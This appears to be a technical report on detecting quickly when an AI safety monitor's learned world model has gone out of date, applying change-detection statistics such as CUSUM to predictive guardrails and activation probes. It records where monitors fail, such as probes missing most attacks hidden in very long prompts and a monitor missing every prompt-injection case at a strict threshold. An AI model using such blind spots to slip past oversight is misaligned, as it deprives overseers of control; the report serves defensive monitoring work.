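# Detecting Quickly When an AI Safety Monitor's Model of the World Has Gone Out of Date

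## Safety monitors and how the models inside them go out of date

An AI safety monitor is a system that watches another AI system and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. Some monitors read the requests that users send or the answers they get back. Others read the numbers a model computes internally, or check each action proposed by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own.

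Many monitors depend on a learned model of what they watch, such as a model of how a website responds to a click or of which internal states of a language model accompany a request for malware. A learned model of an environment is usually called a "world model", and this report also uses the term for a learned model of another AI system. A world model's training data come from a particular period. Afterwards, developers update the watched system, users make new kinds of requests, and websites change, while the world model stays the same. If it comes to fit so badly that the monitor no longer meets its stated error rates, the monitor is stale. A stale monitor produces no error message, because it still returns scores and verdicts as a sound one does.

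Catching an out-of-date model early is a problem of quickest detection, the branch of statistics that studies how to notice a change in a stream of observations as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. An operator who waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but runs an outdated monitor for longer.

### Guardrails, probes and proofs

A predictive guardrail forecasts what an agent's action will lead to before the agent carries it out. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate desktop software. In its motivating example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's own copy of Python to get the code running. The step looks like a harmless upgrade, and a guardrail without foresight would probably allow it. But it breaks package managers and system services that rely on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling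 the system.

SafePred's world model is an ordinary large language model, Qwen3-Max in the main experiments, which learned during pretraining how websites and devices tend to respond. For each proposed action, it receives a text description of the screen, the action, the user's task, the current plan, the last few steps and a list of safety policies. In one recorded check, the user wanted the agent to write and test a shell script that remounts the home folder as read-only. The agent proposed to save the script and run it with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the terminal would ask for a password and the agent would type the literal word "password". It predicted that this would lead to a failed login and a blocked task, with the risk that the made-up credential would end up in logs or saved scripts. The predicted outcome violated the policy on arbitrary decisions and received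 a risk score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, so SafePred blocked the action and sent the agent an explanation with a suggestion. The agent then proposed to stop at the password prompt and wait for the user, which SafePred scored 0.0 and allowed.

On OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by desktop agents, the agent kept to the safety policies in 99% of tasks with SafePred and in 87% with no guardrail. On WASP, which tests whether agents obey instructions that attackers hide in web content, the figures were 97.6% and 54.8%. Chen and colleagues also report that SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens per task, with about three times the delay. They add that a guardrail of this kind depends on the accuracy and calibration of its forecasts. A model that has gone out of date can therefore make the guardrail less reliable.

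*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large language model with a small recurrent network, which cuts the average check to 25 milliseconds. The network compresses everything the agent has done so far into a fixed-size list of numbers and predicts how that list will change if the proposed action goes ahead. From this prediction it computes two scores, one for the immediate harm the action would do and one for the risk built up over the steps so far. The second score is meant to catch sequences of routine-looking steps that are harmful together, as when an agent leaks a confidential document by finding an internal file, moving it to a workspace folder, and later creating a public link to it. A high immediate score yields the verdict BLOCK, a high combined score yields HOLD, and anything else passes. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the scores of safe runs, so the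 verdicts depend on what safe runs looked like at the time of calibration.

An activation probe instead uses the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Each layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In the simplest probe, training sets one weight for each number in the list. The probe adds up the weighted numbers for each token, averages the sums over the tokens, and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in the user-facing versions of Gemini. In their tests, sending only the probe's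 uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model led to fewer errors than using the probe alone.

A probe learns which pattern of activations goes with danger in one version of one model, but it doesn't forecast anything. The developer trains the probe once, freezes it, and relies on the model's internal representation staying the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) calls this assumption an "implicit contract."

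The world model matters most in "guaranteed safe AI", a family of designs described in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Each design has three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world changes and the model does not, even a correct proof no longer guarantees safety.

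Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability after a thousand steps is about 37%. Engineers can write the world model by hand for an aircraft controller. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, they expect that the model will often have to be learned from data. A learned model describes the world as it was when its data were collected.

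### Four ways to go stale

The most obvious cause is an update to the monitored model. When a developer fine-tunes the model for a customer, its activations can shift, so a frozen probe reads the wrong pattern. Duan found that fine-tuning often causes this problem, while compressing a model to lower-precision number formats rarely does.

The inputs can also change while the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe, an attention probe, only on short prompts. It missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in very long ones, where a harmful request sits among whole code repositories. It raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts. Operators whose users moved from short questions to million-token prompts would therefore see no false alarms, and might well conclude that the monitor was working. Kramár and colleagues compared test sets, not successive months,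 so the experiment shows how large the damage can be but not how fast it develops. Training the same type of probe on long prompts cut the misses to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case with an unchanged model. Standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another scored 63 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

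A third possibility is that the environment changes. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. An agent walks left or right along a row of cells, and in the world model each step goes the intended way with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. Then a wind starts to blow from the left, so steps to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and steps to the left with only 0.55. Real environments also change, sometimes in response to the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, which undermines a safety record collected when traffic was less aggressive.

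Lastly, the meaning of a danger sign can change. Suppose a company's agents regularly share files with a contractor at an outside address, and the guardrail has learned to allow this. Once the contract ends, the same action is a leak, even though the guardrail still correctly forecasts what clicking "share" will do. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, meaning a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels. Comparing forecasts with outcomes will not reveal it, because the forecasts are still right, so someone has to supply new judgements about what counts as harmful.

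In practice the causes occur together and are hard to tell apart. A new version of an agent tends to attract new users, who bring new tasks on new websites. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a gap between prediction and observation can come from a mismatched model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and that the gap alone does not identify which.

### Stale, or never any good

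A monitor's world model has gone out of date if the monitor once met its error rates and then, at a moment called the change point, began to fall short. Some world models fall short from the start. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models forecast safety violations. They gave seven prediction models recorded runs of agents in two settings, office-type digital workflows and simulated household chores. At each point, the model had to judge whether the current action, or an action up to five steps later, would break a safety rule.

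Overall accuracy was often fairly high, but recall, the share of truly risky actions that a model flags, was often weak. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because risky actions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A model that flags 10 of those 50 and nothing else is right 960 times, an accuracy of 96%, but misses 40 of the risky actions. Zhao and colleagues also found that several models lost much of their recall when they had to look beyond the current action, though the decline was not steady for every model. The forecasts were poor from the start, even though the tests involved no updates or changes in the environment.

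The distinction matters because a change detector compares the present with a reference period. If the monitor already missed most dangers in that period, missing most of them next month is not a change, and the detector will correctly raise no alarm. Only testing the monitor on known cases before deployment can reveal this problem.

A definition of staleness can also be too strict. Kurečka and colleagues observe that a model learned from finite data almost never matches its environment exactly, so an alarm for any mismatch is practically certain to go off eventually. They therefore test against a range, which in the toy example means that the world model allows any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85 and only values outside that range count as a discrepancy. Any usable definition of staleness needs some tolerance of this kind, so the one adopted here refers to stated error rates rather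 than a perfect fit.

Zhao and colleagues also found that wrong forecasts can raise an agent's safety score, which makes a bad world model harder to detect. They ran agents under a guardrail that had to approve each action, then tampered with its forecasts. With normal forecasts, agents built on the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.1 out of 100 for keeping to safety boundaries and 82.4 for completing tasks. With reversed forecasts, which labeled safe actions risky and risky ones safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text also raised the safety score slightly and reduced task completion. A low count of safety violations therefore doesn't show that the world model is accurate, and an operator who wants to know whether it still fits has to check its forecasts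 directly.

### Two alarms that are easy to confuse

When SafePred blocks a command because it looks dangerous, it raises an alarm about the agent, and someone stops or inspects the action. A staleness detector raises an alarm about SafePred itself when SafePred's forecasts no longer fit what happens. That alarm is a reason to inspect SafePred and to doubt the verdicts it has issued since the change, including every approval.

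A monitor and the staleness detector that checks it can each raise false alarms. In a test on recorded web tasks, SafePred labelled 4.5% of safe actions as unsafe, which is a false-positive rate for the monitor. A staleness detector raises a false alarm when it signals that SafePred is out of date even though SafePred is working properly. The usual measure of how often this happens is the average number of observations between these false alarms, here called the false-alarm interval.

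The number of alarms a monitor raises is a useful signal, but it cannot replace the second level because a rise or fall has more than one possible explanation. A sudden rise could mean that attackers have arrived, or that harmless traffic has changed in a way the monitor misreads. A fall could mean that there are fewer attacks, or that the monitor is missing them, like the attention probe that missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms on them. Telling these explanations apart requires further evidence about what the monitor should have flagged.

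### Where the idea of a runtime check comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues recognized that the world model in their design could be wrong. As part of what they call deployment infrastructure, they suggest monitoring the AI system while it runs and checking "for signs that the world model is inaccurate", so that operators could disable the system if such signs appear. A self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller on the road, so they also ask for a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Their sketch of an autonomous car includes runtime monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold.

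The same passage suggests a way to rely less on detection. Operators can deploy the system only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This limits how long a stale model can stay in use, even if nobody notices the problem. But a model that goes out of date on the first day could still be used for the rest of the period, and frequent re-verification costs money. The passage gives no method for the runtime check it proposes, and doesn't specify which statistic to watch, how much delay is acceptable or what rate of false alarms to allow.

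Statisticians have worked on those missing parts for decades, mostly for factories. In statistical process control, engineers measure a production line's output continuously and intervene when the measurements drift from their normal pattern. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a June 2026 discussion article for *The American Statistician*, Xie (2026) argues that deployed language models should be monitored the same way. Engineers would then check whether the system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether a given answer is good.

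In Xie's scheme, each completed interaction yields a score for some property of interest, such as calibration, safety or agreement with later feedback. The scores follow one distribution, F₀, before an unknown time κ and another, F₁, after it. A detector combines the scores so far into a single statistic and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold b. The operator chooses b to keep false alarms acceptably rare while F₀ holds. Xie's examples of what can drift include the prompts, the model, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, its tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate, fall back on another system, start an audit, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature.

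The article is a position paper and reports no experiments. It is also about the language model, whereas this report is about the monitor that watches it. But the scheme carries over directly if the score measures how well the monitor's world model fits, for instance the error in each forecast. Xie also warns that successive interactions are not independent, since users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back in. This matters for calibration, because a formula that assumes independence can get the false-alarm rate badly wrong.

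Others have since made similar proposals. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that world models for cars and robots should expose their limits and have their critical assumptions checked during operation, because new sensors or traffic rules can invalidate earlier experience. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that tracks its prediction error and discards most of its outdated training data when it detects a change. Kurečka and colleagues come closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind, with a monitor for formal models that has a proven upper bound on the probability that it will ever raise a false alarm.

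### How much one observation can tell

All of these detectors need to measure how strongly an observation indicates a change. Three concepts are enough for this, and the windy row of cells illustrates them.

A distribution lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For a step to the left, the old distribution gives 0.75 to success and 0.25 to a slip in the wrong direction. With the wind, the new distribution gives 0.55 to success and 0.45 to a slip. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. An outcome is evidence of a change if its ratio is above 1, and evidence against a change if its ratio is below 1.

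| Outcome of a step to the left | Old probability | New probability | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.310 |
| Slip | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.80 | +0.588 |

One slip is only weak evidence of wind, since slips happened before the wind too. But the ratios for successive steps multiply. Ten steps to the left that include five slips give a combined ratio of about 4, so that record is about four times as probable with the wind as without it. Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a running sum in which each slip adds 0.588 and each success subtracts 0.310.

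The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average amount that each observation adds to this sum after the change. Here it is 0.55 × (−0.310) + 0.45 × 0.588, or about 0.094. Before the change, the average is about −0.086, so the sum tends to fall while the old model holds and rise once it fails.

For steps to the right, where the wind raises the success rate from 0.75 to 0.95, the KL divergence is 0.144. The world model is out of date for these steps even though the agent does better than it predicts, and they reveal the change sooner than steps to the left do. For the odds in favour of the wind to reach 100 to 1, the sum must reach 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. At the average rate, that takes about 32 steps to the right or 49 to the left. If the wind were half as strong, the KL divergence for steps to the left would be only 0.025, and reaching the same sum would take about 186 of them.

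## Deciding how much delay and how many false alarms are tolerable

How much evidence to wait for depends on how much harm a late alarm or a false alarm would do. An operator should set limits on both delay and false alarms before choosing a detector. Meeting only one limit is easy, since a detector can avoid all delay by alarming at every observation, or all false alarms by never alarming.

The requirement must therefore include two numbers, a minimum false-alarm interval and a maximum detection delay. The detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between the change point and the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), an introduction to the field, also uses the reciprocal of the false-alarm interval, which it calls the false alarm rate.

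Suppose a predictive guardrail checks 100,000 agent actions a day by forecasting the outcome of each one. While its world model is fresh, 5% of its forecasts are wrong. Then the websites that the agents use change, which makes the guardrail stale and raises the error rate to 8%. The operator allows one false alarm about staleness every 100 days, which is a false-alarm interval of 10 million actions.

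### How long a stale guardrail can keep running

The limit on delay should come from the harm done in the meantime. On average, the extra harm is

dangerous actions per hour × increase in the share that gets through × hours of delay.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 a day, and the guardrail lets a dangerous action through whenever its forecast misses. It then lets through 5 a day when fresh and 8 when stale, a difference of 3 a day, or 0.125 an hour. If the operator will accept an average of one extra dangerous action per change, the guardrail can stay stale for 8 hours.

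This answer depends on the estimate of how many actions are dangerous, which is usually the least certain figure. During an attack, one action in 100 might be dangerous, and the same tolerance would allow a delay of only 48 minutes. Planning for the busiest plausible day is safer than planning for an average one. The size of the change matters too. If a monitor facing 100 attacks a day went from missing 10% of them to missing 88%, the gap that Kramár and colleagues found between short and very long prompts, it would let through an extra attack about every 18 minutes.

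Small changes are usually harder to catch in time than large ones, even though they leave more time to detect them. Halving the size of a change doubles the time available, but in the windy row of cells, halving the wind roughly quadrupled the number of steps needed to detect it. Anyone setting a requirement therefore has to specify the smallest change that matters, which for this guardrail is the rise from 5% to 8%.

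Designers of emergency shutdown systems work to a similar deadline, which IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls the process safety time. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, quotes the standard's definition. The period runs from a failure that could cause a hazardous event to "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event. If a motor exceeds its safe speed, for example, the shutdown system has to detect this and stop the motor within that time.

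IEC 61508 also covers faults in the safety system itself, which are a closer parallel to a stale monitor. Automatic diagnostics test for these faults at intervals, so a fault can go unnoticed for a whole interval. The standard therefore requires "the sum of the diagnostic test interval" and the time needed "to achieve or maintain a safe state" to be less than the process safety time. In IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, the deadline depends on the process alone, according to Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511*. The safety system has to meet that deadline even when the process responds slowly, as when a vessel takes time to cool.

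For the guardrail, the 8 hours have to cover everything from the change to the remedy. If staff may need two hours to answer the alarm and switch the agents to a fallback, six hours, or 25,000 actions, remain for detection. Waiting for outcomes uses up some of those six hours, since nobody can check a forecast about a file transfer until the transfer finishes.

The parallel with machinery is imperfect because a stale guardrail can let a dangerous action through at any moment. In this example, there is a 12% chance that an extra dangerous action gets through in the first hour. The 8-hour limit keeps average harm down but can't rule harm out. If a single dangerous action would be catastrophic, no detection delay is short enough, and the operator needs a second monitor that does not fail in the same way. Similarly, Analog Devices says the timing rule for machinery really applies to systems with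 one safety channel, because a second channel can still bring the machine to a safe state.

### Good scores can hide late alarms

Developers often rate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen healthy case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure when the alarm comes, and De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* how much this omission can matter. They studied responses in which a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set would raise an alarm, then compared the time of the first alarm with the start of the loop.

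On the model Apertus, one rule raised an alarm when a response reached the limit. It caught every loop and had an AUROC of 0.999, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began, too late to stop anything. An activation probe with nearly the same AUROC raised its first alarm before the loop in 66% of cases, with a median lead of 172 tokens. On another model, Mistral, the same kind of probe caught 99% of loops, but its median alarm came 108 tokens after they began. Timing can also get worse without a visible drop in detection. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the probe for a third model, Llama, still caught almost every loop, but the share of these it flagged in advance fell from 59% to 20%.

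A staleness detector usually can't warn of a change before it happens, but how long it takes to detect the change still matters. A quarterly review that finds every stale guardrail has a perfect detection rate but a delay of up to three months. To measure delay, engineers need a test in which they know when the change occurred, for instance by inserting one at a chosen point in recorded traffic.

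The average delay can mislead if it leaves out the changes the detector missed. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested detectors that raise an alarm when a language model starts making things up. The best reacted within 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught. But at the chosen false-alarm rate, every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

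A monitor with a good AUROC can still catch nothing under a tight limit on false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation monitors on agents that had just read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The sample is small, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but a working monitor would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

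### How many false alarms staff can handle

How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends mainly on the work they cause. Suppose it takes eight hours of staff time to establish that an alarm was false, and the team can spare 30 hours a year for this. It can then handle 3.75 false alarms a year, or roughly one every 100 days. False alarms may also interrupt useful work. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that signals when a quantum computer's calibration has gone out of date. A false alarm from this detector takes the machine out of service for a needless recalibration. An operator who suspends its AI agents at every alarm similarly loses the use of them each time an alarm is false.

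Even at one false alarm every 100 days, about two alarms in three will be false if the guardrail goes stale twice a year. That may still be acceptable, since wasting eight hours is better than running a stale guardrail for weeks, but staff should know to expect it. They should also know that 100 days is an average. If false alarms arrive at random, there is a 26% chance of one in the first 30 days.

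Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent safe cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 300 days without a false alarm to show that the chance of one is below 1% a day. Most operators can't wait that long, so they will have to rely largely on replayed or simulated data.

A false-alarm rate can look much stricter than it is if readers mistake its units. The table converts some of the guardrail's false-alarm rates between units, assuming that each session has 20 actions and that false alarms occur independently at each action.

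| Rate per action | Rate per session | Average number per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 | 100 days |

The same conversion matters for the guardrail's own alarms about agents. If each check of a safe action has a probability p of a false alarm, a safe task with n independent checks has a probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of at least one false alarm. Gao calculates that at a rate of 5% per check, 40% of safe tasks raise a false alarm with ten checks and 64% with twenty. If the checks are not independent, the figure for ten can lie anywhere between 5% and 50%. Itkin converts in the other direction and finds that a detector that checks every token needs a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token to keep false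 alarms to 1% of documents of about 120 tokens.

False alarms also add up across detectors, since an operator might run a separate detector for each customer or website. If 100 independent detectors each raise one false alarm per 100 days, the team gets about one a day. If each takes eight hours to investigate, that is more than a full-time job. To bring the total back to one per 100 days, each detector could raise only one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the detectors are not independent, the average total is the same, but false alarms tend to cluster, for instance when a fault in a shared log sets off dozens of detectors at once.

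### Choosing which delay to limit

The six-hour limit on detection is an average, and the requirement has to state what it averages over. The delay depends on when the change comes and on the observations before it. A detector that adds up evidence will raise the alarm sooner if its sum is already near the threshold when the change comes than if the sum is at zero. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no detector with a given false-alarm interval has the shortest average delay for every possible change point.

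Statisticians have three standard ways of handling this. In the table, T is the time of the alarm, ν is the change point, and γ is the required false-alarm interval.

| Formulation | Assumption about the change point | Limit on false alarms | Delay to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Random, with known probabilities | Probability that T comes before ν is at most α | Average of T − ν over all change points, counting false alarms as zero |
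| Pollak | Unknown, but unrelated to earlier observations | Average T with no change is at least γ | Average of T − ν if no false alarm came first, for the worst ν |
| Lorden | Unknown, and possibly related to earlier observations | Average T with no change is at least γ | Average of T − ν for the worst ν and the worst earlier observations |

In the simplest version of Albert Shiryaev's formulation, the change has the same small chance of occurring at each observation. The best detector updates the probability that the change has already happened and alarms when that probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that if the observations carry very little information, the detector ends up alarming based on elapsed time, once enough has passed to make a change likely.

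Limiting the probability of a false alarm suits faults with a long record, such as wear in a machine part. Operators have no such record for website redesigns or new kinds of attack. Without one, that probability has no definite value, because the longer the guardrail stays up to date, the more likely a false alarm is to come before a real change. Moshe Pollak and Lorden therefore set a minimum average time between false alarms.

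Shiryaev's and Pollak's formulations both assume that the chance of a change does not depend on the observations so far, while Lorden's allows it to. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, argues that this is the real difference between Lorden's formulation and Pollak's, rather than Lorden's apparent pessimism in giving a delay at least as long as Pollak's for the same detector. For an AI monitor, the assumption is often false. A run of failures may prompt a developer to update the agent, and attackers may switch tactics when they see which actions the guardrail blocks. Lorden's formulation is therefore the best fit for a monitor whose change times nobody can forecast. Moustakides also warns that engineers who choose change points in simulations without regard to the observations build in the narrower assumption, which favours detectors designed for it.

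Lorden's measure of delay is more cautious than Pollak's, but Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that the two are equal for CUSUM, the detector that minimizes Lorden's delay. Pollak's delay is harder to minimize exactly. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) gives the first general solution for any finite false-alarm interval, whereas earlier general results mostly held only in the limit of very long intervals. For an interval of 10 million actions, the older approximations are probably good enough.

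An operator sometimes knows when a change could have happened, for example when the developer announces each new version of the agent. Moustakides analyses a similar case, in which only earthquakes can damage a building and engineers know when each one occurred. A detector that uses these times is faster on average, but the gain is large only if the events are rare. Relying on announcements alone would also be risky, since websites change without notice.

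Limiting the average delay suits the guardrail because the expected harm grows in proportion to the delay. It works less well when the harm comes all at once, as when an agent is due to send a batch of irreversible payments at midnight. Many alarms could then come too late even if the delay averages only six hours. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection to the standard formulations. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) keeps the limit on false alarms but maximizes the probability of an alarm within a fixed window, in versions modelled on Pollak's and Lorden's formulations.

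For the guardrail, false alarms must be at least 10 million actions apart on average while 5% of forecasts miss. When the share of misses rises to 8%, the average detection delay must be at most 25,000 actions, whenever the change happens and whatever the earlier observations were.

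## The CUSUM detector and the shortest possible delay

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is the standard detector for a requirement like the guardrail's. It keeps a running total that rises with evidence of a change and falls with evidence against one, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Under Lorden's formulation, no detector with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter delay if the observations are independent and the operator knows their distributions before and after the change.

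### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM starts from S₀ = 0. After each observation, it adds the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of that observation's likelihood ratio. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of observation t)

The alarm comes the first time Sₜ reaches a threshold b.

For the guardrail, each observation is a forecast that either came true or missed. Misses make up 5% of forecasts while the guardrail is fresh and 8% once it is stale. A miss therefore adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.470, and a correct forecast subtracts 0.032, since ln(0.92/0.95) is negative. A short run of forecasts might look like this:

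| Forecast | Change | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.032 | 0 (reset from −0.032) |
| Miss | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| Correct | −0.032 | 0.438 |
| Correct | −0.032 | 0.406 |
| Miss | +0.470 | 0.876 |

Each miss raises the CUSUM total, and it takes about 15 correct forecasts to offset that increase. A fresh guardrail averages 19 correct forecasts per miss, so its total keeps falling back to zero, while a stale one averages only 11.5, so its total climbs.

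Without the reset, a long period of good performance would delay the detection of a later failure. The total would fall by about 700 a day while the guardrail was fresh, reaching roughly −70,000 after 100 days. If the guardrail then went stale, the total would take 86 days just to return to zero. The reset prevents this delay by keeping the total from falling below zero.

The reset also gives an estimate of when the change happened. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that Sₜ equals the evidence for a change at the starting point that fits the data best. That point is the last time the total was at zero. Flammia and colleagues propose using this estimate to decide which quantum computations to discard and rerun after an alarm. Staff could similarly use it to decide which of the guardrail's approvals to review first.

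The British statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 for industrial quality control. Factories already used Walter Shewhart's control charts, which judge each measurement or batch separately. A chart of single forecasts would be useless for the guardrail because a miss looks the same whether the guardrail is fresh or stale, so the chart could only alarm at every miss or never. Judging forecasts in batches would help, but a run of slightly bad batches might never trigger an alarm, since the chart ignores earlier ones. Shewhart's method does maximize the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change, which makes it better suited to large, sudden failures.

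A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts after 500 observations by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small a change to see in a plot. In the run they show, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

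Raising the threshold is usually worth the added delay. False alarms become exponentially rarer while the delay grows only linearly, as Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*. For the guardrail, each point added to the threshold makes the interval between false alarms about 2.7 times as long and adds about 124 checks to the delay.

Mahmood and colleagues used a form of CUSUM to detect when a model had gone out of date, though the model is not a safety monitor. It predicts an upper limit on radio interference, so that a transmitter can reserve enough capacity to get a message through the first time. The limit is supposed to hold 99% of the time. In most of their simulated shifts in interference, it held only 59% to 75% of the time without updates to the model, although the predictions still looked plausible. Waiting for lost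 messages would have meant allowing the failures the model was meant to prevent, so they applied the detector to the interference levels instead. Compared with refitting on all past data and keeping the model's old categories, rebuilding the categories after each alarm reduced the capacity used by 5.7% to 13.2%, and the limit held about as often.

### Why no detector can be much faster

For long false-alarm intervals, the shortest possible detection delay is approximately

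ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ KL divergence.

The numerator is the amount of evidence the detector needs, and the denominator is the average amount that each observation supplies after the change.

A faster detector would break the limit on false alarms. Suppose one usually caught the guardrail's change within 1,000 checks. At a KL divergence of 0.0081, those checks would supply about 8.1 units of evidence on average. A record with that much evidence is e^8.1, or about 3,200, times as probable with the change as without it. A fresh guardrail would therefore produce such a record in roughly one of every 3,200 stretches of 1,000 checks, or once every few million checks. The detector cannot distinguish these records from real staleness, so it would raise false alarms more often than the limit of once per 10 million checks unless it waited for more evidence.

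Page designed CUSUM by intuition and did not prove that it was the best possible method. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, formalized this kind of reasoning by proving a lower bound on the delay of every detector. He also showed that CUSUM's delay gets proportionally closer to this bound as the false-alarm interval grows. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, write that much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

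Lorden's result left open whether another detector might do better at the shorter intervals used in practice. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any required interval. Ya'acov Ritov reached the same result in 1990 by a different argument. Xie and colleagues note that the approximate bound also holds for Pollak's less cautious measure of delay, so switching to that measure would not allow much faster detection.

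### How quickly the guardrail's staleness could be detected

The natural logarithm of the required false-alarm interval, 10 million checks, is 16.1. Dividing it by the KL divergence of 0.0081 gives a delay of about 1,995 checks. At 100,000 checks a day, that is 29 minutes. During those checks, a stale guardrail makes about 160 wrong forecasts, compared with about 100 for a fresh one.

| Share of forecasts that miss | False-alarm interval | KL divergence | Approximate delay in checks | Approximate time |
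|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 8% | 10 million checks (100 days) | 0.0081 | 1,995 | 29 minutes |
| Rises from 5% to 8% | 100 million checks (1,000 days) | 0.0081 | 2,280 | 33 minutes |
| Rises from 5% to 20% | 10 million checks (100 days) | 0.140 | 115 | Under 2 minutes |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 285 checks, or four minutes. The size of the change affects the delay much more. A rise to 20% is five times as large as a rise to 8%, but the detector finds it 17 times as fast.

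These figures are first-order approximations that include only the part of the delay that grows with the false-alarm interval. They omit a roughly constant part, which can be large when the change is small. For the rise to 8%, a finer approximation gives a delay of about 1,260 checks, or 18 minutes, with the threshold set for exactly one false alarm per 10 million checks. The 1,995 checks are therefore a cautious estimate for planning, and an exactly calibrated detector can have a shorter delay. Estimates of the extra delay from making false alarms rarer are more reliable, because the constant part cancels out when one delay is subtracted from another.

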